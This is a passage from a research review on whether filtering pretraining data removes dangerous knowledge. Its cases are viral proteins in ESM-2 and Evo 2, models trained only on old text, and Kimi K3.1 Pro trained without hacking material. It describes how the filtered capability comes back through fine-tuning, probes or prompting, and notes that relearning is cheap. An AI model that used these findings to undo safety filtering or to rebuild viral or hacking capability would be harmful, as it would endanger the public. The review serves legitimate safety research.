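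Labelling the data is also harder for frontier developers. Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, including Claude Sonnet 4. They note that it becomes harder to find a more capable labeller as models grow. A company training the most capable model has no better model to label its data, and the new model may learn from clues that the labeller missed. In Rathi and Radford's small-scale tests, a token classifier trained on a weaker classifier's labels did better than the weaker one, while a document classifier did worse. Token filtering may therefore be less affected by this problem, but the models in that test had at most 224 million parameters for each reading direction.

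Filtering might still be worth doing even if large models learn to reconstruct missing knowledge. A reply in the online discussion of the study by Roland and colleagues argues that a model needs more computation to derive virology from material in its prompt than if it had learned the subject in training, and that a company running the model on its own servers can inspect that material. Developers can't inspect the prompts when other people run open-weight models themselves.

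## What protein and genome models learn about viruses they never saw

A filtered text model's success is hard to explain because nobody can be sure what its filter missed. The question is easier to study with biological sequences. Public databases record the source organism of each protein or genome, so researchers can exclude every sequence labelled as viral. They can then search the rest for close matches to viral sequences and exclude those too.

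A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, one for each of the 20 standard kinds. Protein language models such as Meta's ESM-2 are trained on sequences with some letters hidden, and they assign a probability to each amino acid at each hidden position. Genome models work with the four letters of DNA instead. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that the genome model Evo 2 predicts the next letter of a sequence, as a text model predicts the next word. Sequences that don't work tend to die out, so a model that predicts the surviving ones well has learned something about what a working protein needs.

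Filters miss less in protein and genome data than in web data, but they still miss some viral sequences. Retroviruses copy their genes into the DNA of the animals they infect, and animals inherit the remains of ancient infections. Many bacteria also carry dormant viruses in their DNA. A database may label proteins from these viral sequences as human or bacterial, so a filter that relied only on labels would keep them.

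### Five model sizes and four filters

In October 2026, Aaron Maiwald and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with the ESM-2 architecture from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a database of about 50 million protein sequences. Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens, whatever its size or filter.

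They built four filters, each of which removes everything that the narrower ones remove:

| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and their non-viral relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |

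The widest filter counts a protein as a relative of a viral protein if at least 30% of their amino acids are identical across most of the sequence. It removed about 1.9 million non-viral proteins, more than four times the number of viral ones. Some of the 1.9 million were probably viral remains labeled as human or bacterial. Others would have been ordinary cellular proteins that share an ancestor with a viral one, which makes them adjacent data.

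The researchers compared the models on three tasks. The first was the training task, filling in hidden amino acids, on 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins that they kept out of training.

The second task was to predict the effects of mutations. The researchers hide the position that a mutation changes and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the new and the original amino acid:

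score = ln *p*(new) − ln *p*(original)

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 40% and the new one 2%, the score is about −3, which predicts a harmful mutation. The researchers ranked each protein's mutations by this score and measured how well the rankings agreed with 217 sets of laboratory measurements, 31 of them on viral proteins.

The third task was to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The model does not output this directly, so the researchers fitted a simple classifier to its attention weights, using 20 non-viral proteins. They then applied the classifier to 1,403 viral and 1,403 non-viral proteins.

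### The gap at each size

Filtering did more damage on viral proteins as the models grew. The table shows the effect of removing all viruses, and the further effect of removing their relatives as well:

| Parameters | Increase in viral loss, viruses removed | Further increase, relatives also removed | Change in viral mutation score, viruses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
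| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

An increase of 0.173 in loss means that the unfiltered model assigns the correct amino acid about 19% more probability, on a geometric average. From 35 million parameters upwards, each roughly fourfold increase in size widened the gap in loss by about 0.05, and the gap was still widening at the largest size. The change in mutation score was statistically significant only at the two largest sizes. The precision of contact predictions for viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 points at 3 billion. Loss on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any size.

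More training widened the gap too. At 650 million parameters, removing all viruses raised viral loss by 0.038 after 25,000 training steps and by 0.107 after 150,000. The original ESM-2 models trained for 500,000 steps, so Maiwald and colleagues think they may have underestimated the effect of filtering. If a filtered model gradually learned the missing biology from the rest of its data, longer training should have narrowed the gap.

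The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. Two runs on the same data can differ by chance, and the reported statistics cover variation between test proteins but not between runs. The steady trend across five sizes is therefore more reliable than the difference between any two sizes.

### The 36% that arrives without viral data

The filtered models improved with size at predicting the effects of viral mutations, even though their training data contained no labelled viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, their gain was 36% of the unfiltered models' gain on viral proteins and 99% on non-viral proteins.

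A model can achieve part of that 36% without inferring anything about viruses. For example, it can learn from bacteria or mice that charged amino acids seldom belong in the interior of a protein, and then predict that a mutation which puts one there will harm a viral protein. The 36% also includes anything the model learned from non-viral relatives, because this comparison used the filter that left them in the training data. The figure is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit on reconstruction in this test than as a measure of it. It is also imprecise, because it comes from only 31 viral datasets.

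Some laboratory datasets record whether a mutated protein stays stable, and others record fitness, such as how well a virus carrying the mutation grows. At the two largest model sizes, filtering reduced scores more on viral fitness than on viral stability. The result fits the explanation above, because folding follows the same physics in every protein, whereas what a virus needs to grow depends on the virus and its host. However, only six of the 31 viral datasets measure stability, and they cover different proteins from the fitness datasets, so the proteins could account for some of the difference.

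### What related sequences contribute

Under the inference view, losing adjacent data should hurt large models more than small ones. The filter that also removes relatives tests this directly. Removing the relatives accounted for 14% of the total increase in viral loss at 150 million parameters, 22% at 650 million and 33% at 3 billion. At the two smallest sizes, it caused no measurable increase.

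This is some of the best evidence that larger models learn more from adjacent data, but many of the relatives may be viral remains that the labels missed. If so, the larger models were learning more from viral data left in by mistake, rather than inferring viral biology from cellular biology. The trend also depends on single training runs. Even with the relatives in the training data, the filtered model fell further behind its unfiltered counterpart at every step up in size.

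Other viruses seem to help less. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some viral families hardly affected predictions about the rest. We can test whether the remaining viruses help with the missing ones by comparing the narrowest and widest filters on viruses that both exclude. At 650 million parameters, going from the narrowest filter to the widest raised the loss by only 0.007 on influenza A and 0.015 on a group of officially listed pathogens, but by 0.098 on the other viruses that infect humans. The influenza result is weak evidence about inference, because even the unfiltered model had gained only 0.008 from training on viruses. The group with the larger increase consists mostly of retroviruses, which have many relatives in animal genomes.

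*Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) compared unseen proteins from familiar and unfamiliar groups using perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. For a 600-million-parameter model called ESMC, the median perplexity was 3.2 on cellular proteins that were public before its release and 5.3 on cellular proteins added to the database afterward. The median on viral proteins was 15.3, even though the model's training data included viruses.

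A protein absent from a model's training data can thus be easier to predict than one from a group with too few examples in that data. In the database used to train ESMC, cellular proteins outnumber viral ones by about 119 to 1. Filtering out a particular item does very little to guarantee that a model can't predict it if many similar items remain, so the filter has to remove the whole group.

*ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests on viral genomes, reports from controlled comparisons that a wide range of organisms in a genome model's training data matters more than the number of parameters. A small model improved by 67.5% over its original version after training on more diverse data. This supports the exposure view's emphasis on training data, though the comparisons did not involve a safety filter.

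### Why retroviruses account for most of the loss

Retroviruses made up 18% of the viral test proteins. For models with 3 billion parameters, they accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in viral loss caused by filtering, counting only families with at least 20 test proteins. By a rough calculation, filtering raised the loss by about 0.7 on retroviral proteins and 0.05 on the others. The average increase of 0.173 therefore describes neither group well, and a test set with fewer retroviruses would have made the same filter look much weaker.

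The loss on the mutation test is similarly concentrated. Filtering lowered the score by an average of 0.342 on six retroviral datasets, which together account for a little more than half of the total reduction across all 31 datasets. The score for the flavivirus family fell by 0.294, but with only three datasets, the confidence interval includes zero. The score fell by only 0.018 on nine datasets from the influenza family.

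A simpler explanation than reconstruction for the small forget gaps is that the unfiltered model had also learned little about those families, so filtering had little knowledge to remove. The largest unfiltered model predicted retroviruses far better than any other viral family, with a loss of 1.05 compared with 1.64 for the next best. Filtering also tended to worsen predictions more for families that the unfiltered model predicted better, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 at the two largest model sizes.

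It is nevertheless surprising that retroviruses are the worst-affected family, because they have so much in common with cellular DNA. Eukaryotic genomes contain mobile elements that also encode reverse transcriptase, the enzyme retroviruses use to copy RNA into DNA. Bigot and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains why protein models predict retroviral proteins well. When ESMC grew from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, the share of human viral proteins with a perplexity below 5 rose from about 5% to 17%. The share rose much more for retroviruses and papillomaviruses, and hardly changed for several other families.

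But ESMC had trained on viruses, so its improvement could have come from them. When only viruses were removed from the ESM-2 training data, the cellular relatives remained, yet performance still fell most on retroviruses. The relatives may have helped those models, but they did not replace the retroviral sequences. The pattern across families also depends on the model's design. In ProGen2, which predicts amino acids in order instead of filling in blanks, the influenza family was among those that improved most with model size.

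### Fine-tuning on permitted measurements

A filtered model can also score higher on viral data after training on data that its filter would allow. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model whose training data excluded viruses and their relatives, using laboratory measurements from 122 non-viral datasets. Its average score on 18 viral datasets rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the 0.257 that the unfiltered model scored before any fine-tuning.

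That percentage overstates how much the model learned about viruses, because a model also learns the general task of ranking mutations from the measurements. When both models received the same fine-tuning, the gap between them shrank by about a fifth, from 0.116 to 0.091, so most of the filtered model's gain was also available to the unfiltered model.

The results were weaker on a second benchmark, 16 viral datasets from a collection called EVEREST, where the same fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The gap to an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning again shrank by about a fifth, from 0.154 to 0.123. Adding 13 viral datasets to the fine-tuning mixture raised the share of the gap to the original model that was closed from 63% to 82% on the first benchmark and from 33% to 51% on EVEREST. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning three times, but always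 from the same pretrained models.

The 63% is still a warning for developers, because someone who wants better predictions about viral mutations cares about the score, not how the same model would have done with unfiltered training data. Harmless measurements can restore part of that score, though training on the removed sequences restores almost all of it.

### Probing Evo 2

Developers of released models have used similar filters. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, comes in versions of up to 40 billion parameters. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues say they filtered the training data to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes but kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. The model predicted the excluded genomes poorly.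 Its probabilities did not correlate with the measured fitness of viral proteins, and when the developers tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random.

These tests used only the model's output. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) looked for viral knowledge inside the 7-billion-parameter version. Without changing the model's parameters, they fitted linear probes, which are formulas that predict a measured quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal representation.

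To predict the effects of viral mutations, Wei and colleagues trained the probe on 400 measured mutations from each of 14 datasets and tested it on about 148,500 others. Its average rank correlation was 0.159, compared with 0.034 for the model's output alone on a closely related set of mutations. A second probe predicted how virulent influenza strains were in mice, with a correlation of 0.46 at the model's best layer. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model probably acquired harmful knowledge during pretraining despite the filtering.

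Their control experiment suggests a more cautious reading. They fitted the same kinds of probe to Llama 3.1 8B, a text model with no training on DNA sequences. Evo 2's probe beat Llama's by 53% on mutations and by 77% on virulence, which implies that Llama's scored about 0.10 and 0.26. Llama's probe therefore reached more than half of Evo 2's score on each task. That part of the score must come from the measurements used to fit the probe and from patterns in the input that almost any large network would preserve.

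The rest does show that Evo 2 represents viral DNA more usefully than a text model does. But a probe can establish only that a simple formula can extract some quantity from a representation, not that the model uses this information or inferred anything about the excluded viruses. All organisms use nearly the same genetic code, so a model trained on bacteria and animals will represent viral genes in terms of codons, amino acids and familiar protein structures. The probe can learn from its 400 examples how those features relate to fitness in a particular viral protein. It is then tested on other mutations in the same protein, not on a virus for which it has no measurements.

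Wei and colleagues also compare the probe's 0.159 with a similar score from the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, whose training data included viruses. But ESM-2 made its predictions without any laboratory measurements, whereas the probe on Evo 2 had 5,600 to learn from. The two models also differ in design and training data. Measuring how much the filter had removed would require fitting the same probe to a version of Evo 2 trained without the filter, and no such version existed.

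Fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral genomes raised the correlation measured from its output to 0.164 but hardly changed what the probe could extract. If the probe measured knowledge of viruses, training on viruses should have improved its results. The researchers take the lack of change as a sign that the model already had the knowledge, but it may equally mean that the probe was measuring something more general.

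The contact test on ESM-2 avoids most of these problems. It is also a kind of probe, but Maiwald's team fitted it only to non-viral proteins, so it could not learn anything about viruses from its examples. They also applied it to both models in each pair and found a loss from filtering that grew with model size.

The developers of ESM3-open, a protein language model, removed a large set of viral proteins from its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites their finding that this substantially weakened the model's predictions about viral mutations. Yet Bigot and colleagues found that a linear probe could still separate viral proteins from cellular ones in the model's internal representations. The probe's success is easy to mistake for knowledge of viruses. Viral proteins are unusual, so the model can represent them differently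 without knowing how they work, just as someone who reads only English could sort Finnish pages from English ones without understanding any Finnish.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether training on some viruses helps a model predict related ones. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on every species in a genus except one, and the model soon predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. It did much worse when they left out a genus and trained on the rest of the family. In one of the two families tested, perplexity on the missing genus fell by about 20% but stayed above that of the harmless DNA. In the other, it did not fall significantly.

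Species in the same genus share so much of their sequence that training on one is close to training on another. The result shows that a filter aimed at single species would be easy to undermine, but not that a model can infer the properties of a distantly related virus from general biology.

These scores have limited practical importance. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes correlations of around 0.2 as too modest and unreliable for easy misuse. Maiwald and colleagues caution that their tests measure prediction and not the ability to cause harm.

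### How far the results apply to text

Filtered protein models, like filtered text models, fall further behind their unfiltered versions as model size increases. Errors in a text classifier are unlikely to explain this shared trend, because the protein filter relied on recorded species and measured similarity, not on a classifier's judgement about a document's subject.

A protein model's failure to reconstruct viral biology does not imply that a large text model would fail to reconstruct medicine. Documents describe one another's contents, so a history of sailing can summarise a medical discovery in a sentence, but proteins contain no such summaries. A text corpus therefore offers more hints about an excluded subject, and more places where a filter can miss relevant text. Text models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which could help them infer missing facts, while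 ESM-2 fills in a blank without any written reasoning.

The difference between stability and fitness has a plausible counterpart in models trained on text, where general principles of chemistry may carry over to an excluded subject more readily than the details of a particular organism. But this is an analogy, and there are few viral stability datasets even for proteins.

The experiment with relatives would be the most valuable one to repeat with text. Text has no accepted equivalent of 30% sequence identity, but a developer could rank permitted documents by their closeness to the forget domain and remove them in successive layers. Shilov and colleagues tried a version of this on Wikipedia at a single model size. Repeating it at several sizes would show whether the drop in performance from losing adjacent text also grows with model size. Across the three largest protein models, the drop from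 losing relatives rose from 14% to 33% of the total drop.

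## Which kinds of excluded knowledge can be worked out by reasoning

A filter may not work equally well on everything it removes, as the contrast between viral stability and viral fitness suggested. The model may be able to work out some parts of an excluded subject from what it still learns, but not others.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Suppose a developer removes every document about clocks from the training data but keeps the rest of physics, engineering and history. Some of the missing knowledge follows from principles that remain. A pendulum of length *L* takes a time *T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*) to swing back and forth, where *g* is the strength of gravity, and steel lengthens by about 12 parts per million for each degree of warming. From these two facts, a model could work out that a device that counts the swings of a steel pendulum loses about five seconds a day when the room warms by 10 °C.

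A model might also assemble a missing skill, such as clockmaking, from skills its training data still teaches. Choosing gears so that the minute hand turns twelve times for each turn of the hour hand takes arithmetic and some mechanics, and texts on mills and bicycles teach both. Unlike a deduction, a skill can be partly recovered. The model might manage simple gears but fail to design the mechanism that keeps the pendulum swinging.

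Contingent facts could have been otherwise, so a model can learn them only from an experiment or a record. John Harrison's sea watch was about five seconds slow when it reached Jamaica in 1762, and a model could not derive that figure from physics. Many derivations also depend on contingent facts. If the filter had removed the expansion rate of steel, the model could still infer that a clock with a steel pendulum runs slow in warm weather, but not by how much.

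Practical know-how is what people learn by doing and rarely write down, such as how much oil a pivot needs or how a badly adjusted clock sounds. A filter has little such text to remove, and the unfiltered model would know little of it either. The forget gap could therefore be close to zero even if the filtered model reconstructed nothing. The filtering experiments measured loss and written answers, which are poor measures of hands-on skill, so the evidence concerns the other three kinds of knowledge.

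### Why a proof is the easiest case

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. Nobody had found the disproof before, so no training document could have stated it.

Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers the disproof a real conceptual advance, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make discoveries like Einstein's. Mullainathan says the model introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply searching by brute force. It also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. Models can therefore combine available ideas into a conclusion that no document contains, as the inference view requires.

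But a proof needs no measurements or records, so the model already had everything the conclusion depended on. It had also read the mathematics closest to the problem, the sort of text a filter would remove, and Erdős had already stated the question precisely.

A model can also attempt a proof many times, because a person or a computer can check each attempt. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one correct proof after 5,000 attempts is over 99%, and the checker can identify it. A model could also guess 5,000 figures for the error of Harrison's watch, but it could not tell which was right without the record. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Breen (2026) lists several conditions under which current models do well on research problems, and he considers the most important to be whether someone can clearly prove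 or disprove a proposed solution.

Excluded scientific knowledge often falls between these cases. A model can check its reasoning about a pendulum against the physics it has learned, but testing a prediction about a new alloy may require a laboratory experiment.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that a language model could plausibly prove theorems from given premises but is "structurally incapable" of the leap that produces new ones. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture does not refute this, because the axioms were given. The limit would offer developers little protection if the excluded knowledge needed no new premises, as when a filter removes text about clocks but leaves in the laws of motion.

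### Models trained on text from before a given year

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of whether a model can arrive at new premises. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could rediscover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Such a model is in effect a filtered model whose forget domain is everything people learned after 1911.

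Researchers have to train a model from scratch to make its knowledge end at an earlier date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned about later events.

Zhang Jiaxin describes an early attempt by Michael Hla, an independent researcher, to get a model trained on text from before 1900 to work out later physics. Hla gave the model, Machina Mirabilis, a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It usually failed, producing plausible physics for the period without apparent understanding. Even the good answer is weak evidence of discovery,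 because Hla had chosen the clues and could recognise a promising phrase among many poor ones.

In another experiment, Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but not the single law of gravity behind them. It produced a different, incorrect law for each system. A model may thus learn to predict a subject's data without learning the principle from which a person could derive the rest of the subject.

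Talkie, with 13 billion parameters, is the largest of the historical models with a published size. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a second model on recent web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The second model did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that badly scanned pages and a different mix of subjects explain part of the remaining gap.

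Levine and colleagues tested historical and modern models of several sizes on Python programming, a skill that did not exist in 1930. Each prompt included a few example programs, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The historical models did far worse than the modern ones but improved slowly and steadily with scale. Their correct programs were all single lines or small changes to an example. In the best one, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

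Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but a model with 100 attempts might also find a one-character change by luck. The improvement with scale is more informative, because it suggests that larger models can work out more of a missing skill from arithmetic, logic and a few examples. Part of that improvement may come from larger models learning better from the prompt, rather than from having inferred anything about programming beforehand.

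Later events were harder for the models to predict. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's loss per byte, which is higher when the model predicts text less well, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a similar rise around the cut-off years of several historical models, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025.

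However, a rise in surprise is an imprecise measure of ignorance. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model with a cut-off of 1840, found that surprise began to rise gradually before the cut-off, because the court chronicles that dominated the model's later training text ended in 1820. Surprise also rose in a model whose training collection included the history used in the test, so differences in the text itself must account for some of the effect.

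The models' output included some facts from after their training cutoff. A 7-billion-parameter version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, and the output of the 13-billion-parameter version reflected knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues attribute this to documents that their filter missed. Inference is not a serious alternative explanation, because nobody could deduce the title of a 1933 law from the newspapers of 1930.

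Contingent facts, which no reasoning could produce, can help researchers tell whether a model reconstructed filtered knowledge or learned it from text the filter missed. If the model answers questions about such facts correctly, the filter has missed something. If it fails on those questions but succeeds on ones whose answers follow from permitted text, inference becomes the more likely explanation. *A Language Model from 1913* applies the first test by treating a correct answer about an event after the cut-off as a sign of leaked data.

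When a model has neither the facts nor clues to them, it answers from what it has read. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), a model trained on classical Chinese explained the internet in terms of Qing dynasty manufacturing quotas and Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade. Rathi and Radford's filtered models made the same kind of mistake when they answered a question about colds as if it were about temperature.

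These failures don't show what a more capable model would do. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as GPT-3.5. Such a model would still be far weaker than the models that now prove new theorems, and a 1911 cut-off would leave less text than a 1930 one. If a model failed Hassabis's test today, the cause might be too little training data rather than a limit on reasoning.

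### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the skill of hacking

The most capable model with a published comparison is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. Moonshot wanted to release the model's parameters without giving everyone a stronger hacking tool than those already available. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company removed security-related material from the training data and kept general programming material.

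Moonshot measured the result on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The loss looks smaller in points because the unfiltered version scored near the top of the scale. The released model kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points that the unfiltered version had gained over K3, or 83% of the gain. By that measure alone, a very large model appears to have put together a missing skill from the programming skills its developer left in.

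The main difficulty is that K3.1 Pro already had some of the excluded knowledge before the removal began. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", meaning that the company trained the finished K3 further. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), which summarises Moonshot's account, places the removal at two later stages, mid-training and reinforcement learning. Mid-training is much like EleutherAI's annealing. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever succeeds.

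The released model therefore probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. Further practice at ordinary programming may have helped the model use that knowledge without having to reconstruct much. In Rathi and Radford's tests, filtering was much less effective when it started late, and Moonshot started filtering even later.

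The test also supplied some of the facts. Maier explains that the model received the program's source code and a short hint for each task, and passed a task if any of three attempts worked. The test therefore measures how well the model finds and uses a flaw, not whether it remembers particular flaws. Allowing three attempts may make the filter's effect look smaller. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the scores of 90.5% and 81% would correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% on a single attempt, a gap of 12 points instead of 9.5. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these rates are only illustrative.

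The three scores have other possible explanations, because they do not measure how much security text the filter missed or how much other text it removed. To interpret the 9.5-point difference, readers would also need to know the number of tasks and whether both versions of K3.1 Pro received the same amount of training. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the rise in hacking ability to security content in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Yet most of the rise remained when the company removed both. Either general programming practice contributed most of it, or the company failed to remove a good deal of relevant material.

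A cleaner test would exclude security text from all of pretraining but keep programming text. If the model still learned to exploit software flaws, that would be good evidence that it can work out the skill from the remaining text.

### Precise facts and general dispositions

Developers also filter training data to prevent behaviour such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI hypothesise that filtering works against precise knowledge but not against dispositions of this kind.

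For knowledge, they cite their own closed-book biology results and a study by Lee and colleagues, who reached a similar conclusion with models of up to 500 million parameters. For dispositions, they cite Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues, who removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and then trained the models to behave safely. Some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones, which led both groups to suggest that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

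O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on models from Maini and colleagues. The filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and an attacker could also elicit the unwanted behaviour by putting examples of it in the prompt.

Rathi and Radford found that models trained with a token filter on medicine generalised better from refusal training than the unfiltered model did. If models generally had to understand a subject to refuse questions about it, the filter should have made medical refusals harder to teach. The need for understanding therefore seems not to extend to factual subjects, as O'Brien and colleagues would expect.

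The difference can be explained by what each filter leaves in the training data. A model that has never seen an insult can still call someone stupid, because the word and the grammar appear throughout the remaining text. It needs no missing fact to be rude, so a few examples may be enough to bring the behaviour out. But it can't work out the result of Harrison's voyage from words and grammar alone.

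Filtering can still change what a model does by default. Rathi and Radford cite many studies in which removing toxic text made models less toxic. The dispute is about whether the change survives an attack. The evidence on that question compares different things, since the biology tests measure what a model knows and the toxicity tests measure how it behaves under pressure. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to filter a body of facts and a disposition from the same corpus, then apply equally strong attacks to both.

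### Kind of knowledge or size of model

EleutherAI's filter left a 6.9-billion-parameter model at chance on a completion test, while Moonshot AI's lowered the score of a model with trillions of parameters by less than ten points. This doesn't show that filters fail on large models, because the two filters also differed in the kind of knowledge they targeted, the stage of training and the help available in the prompt. Size also cannot explain the newer Kimi model's rise in hacking ability, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* announcement and *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page both list 2.8 trillion parameters.

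A better comparison is between subjects at the same model size. Roland and colleagues found that the slowdown at 800 million parameters was about seven times as large on Lisp code as on cybersecurity papers. This difference was much bigger than the one they found when they increased the model size 100-fold. A plausible reason is that the inventors of Lisp could have chosen another notation, whereas much of cybersecurity follows from how computers work. But the filter was also more thorough for Lisp, which could account for some or all of the difference.

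Marosi and Antal's chess model was trained with a single set of moves withheld, which avoids the problem of comparing two filters. It learned general principles of good play from the rest of the game, but not the specific rule about escaping check. Because both results come from the same model, size cannot explain the difference between them.

The division by kind of knowledge therefore fits the conflicting results better than parameter count does, though the filter's thoroughness and timing explain some of them equally well. If the division is right, larger models should recover more consequences and skills, as the slow improvement at Python suggests, but should still lack contingent facts unless the filter misses text. A filter could then work at any model size on a subject made up mostly of contingent facts, but it might fail suddenly on one made up mostly of consequences once models could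 reason far enough to derive them.

To test which kinds of excluded knowledge can be worked out by reasoning, researchers could sort a benchmark's questions by kind before scoring pairs of models trained with and without the filter. WMDP-Bio, for example, includes questions about what scientists observed in particular experiments and questions about why a method is difficult. Researchers could make this comparison at 6.9 billion parameters with EleutherAI's released models. To learn whether scores on the two kinds of question diverge as models get larger, they would need larger pairs, with one model in each pair filtered from the start of pretraining.

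## How fast filtered models relearn, and what the speed reveals

Researchers can fine-tune a filtered model on the excluded subject and measure how much text it needs to match an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published a similar method in 1885 for measuring memories he could no longer recite. He relearned old lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much time he saved compared with learning them from scratch.

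A closed-book test shows only whether a model can already answer. A model that has learned about collagen and diet might fail every question on scurvy but need only a few pages on the disease to learn the answers, while a model without that background might need several textbooks. The inference view predicts that larger models should need less text, because they get more of the background from permitted data, whereas on the exposure view the amount should depend mainly on how many specific facts the subject contains.

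### Five measurements

EleutherAI fine-tuned its filtered biology models on text about the excluded subject and tested them with questions. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned filtered models on medical articles until their loss on other medical articles matched an unfiltered model's, and *DETER* did the same. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered models on the viral sequences their filters had removed. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained the genome model Evo 2 on viruses of a kind its developers had excluded.

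| Study | Parameters | Excluded subject | Data for relearning | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 6.9 billion | Biothreat proxy knowledge | Up to 305 million tokens | Answers to questions |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medicine | A smaller share of pretraining compute as models grow | Unfiltered model's loss on medical articles |
| *DETER* | 113 million to 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.10 to 0.13 million tokens after document filtering | Unfiltered model's loss on medical articles |
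| *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* | 8 million to 3 billion | Viral proteins | Roughly 1 billion tokens at the two largest sizes | Unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins |
| Black and colleagues | 7 billion | Viruses that infect humans | 110 genomes | No unfiltered twin to match |

The token count for proteins is a conversion from the computation that Maiwald and colleagues report.

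EleutherAI's researchers describe their filtered models as resistant throughout the 305 million tokens, whereas Maiwald and colleagues cite the same figure as the amount needed to recover the lost performance. On either account, the filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

Relearning takes little computing power. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost at under $80 for their largest model and about $50 for one of EleutherAI's runs. EleutherAI's researchers expect good data to be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP benchmark's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. Most viral protein sequences, however, are already public.

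### Why the amounts differ ten-thousandfold

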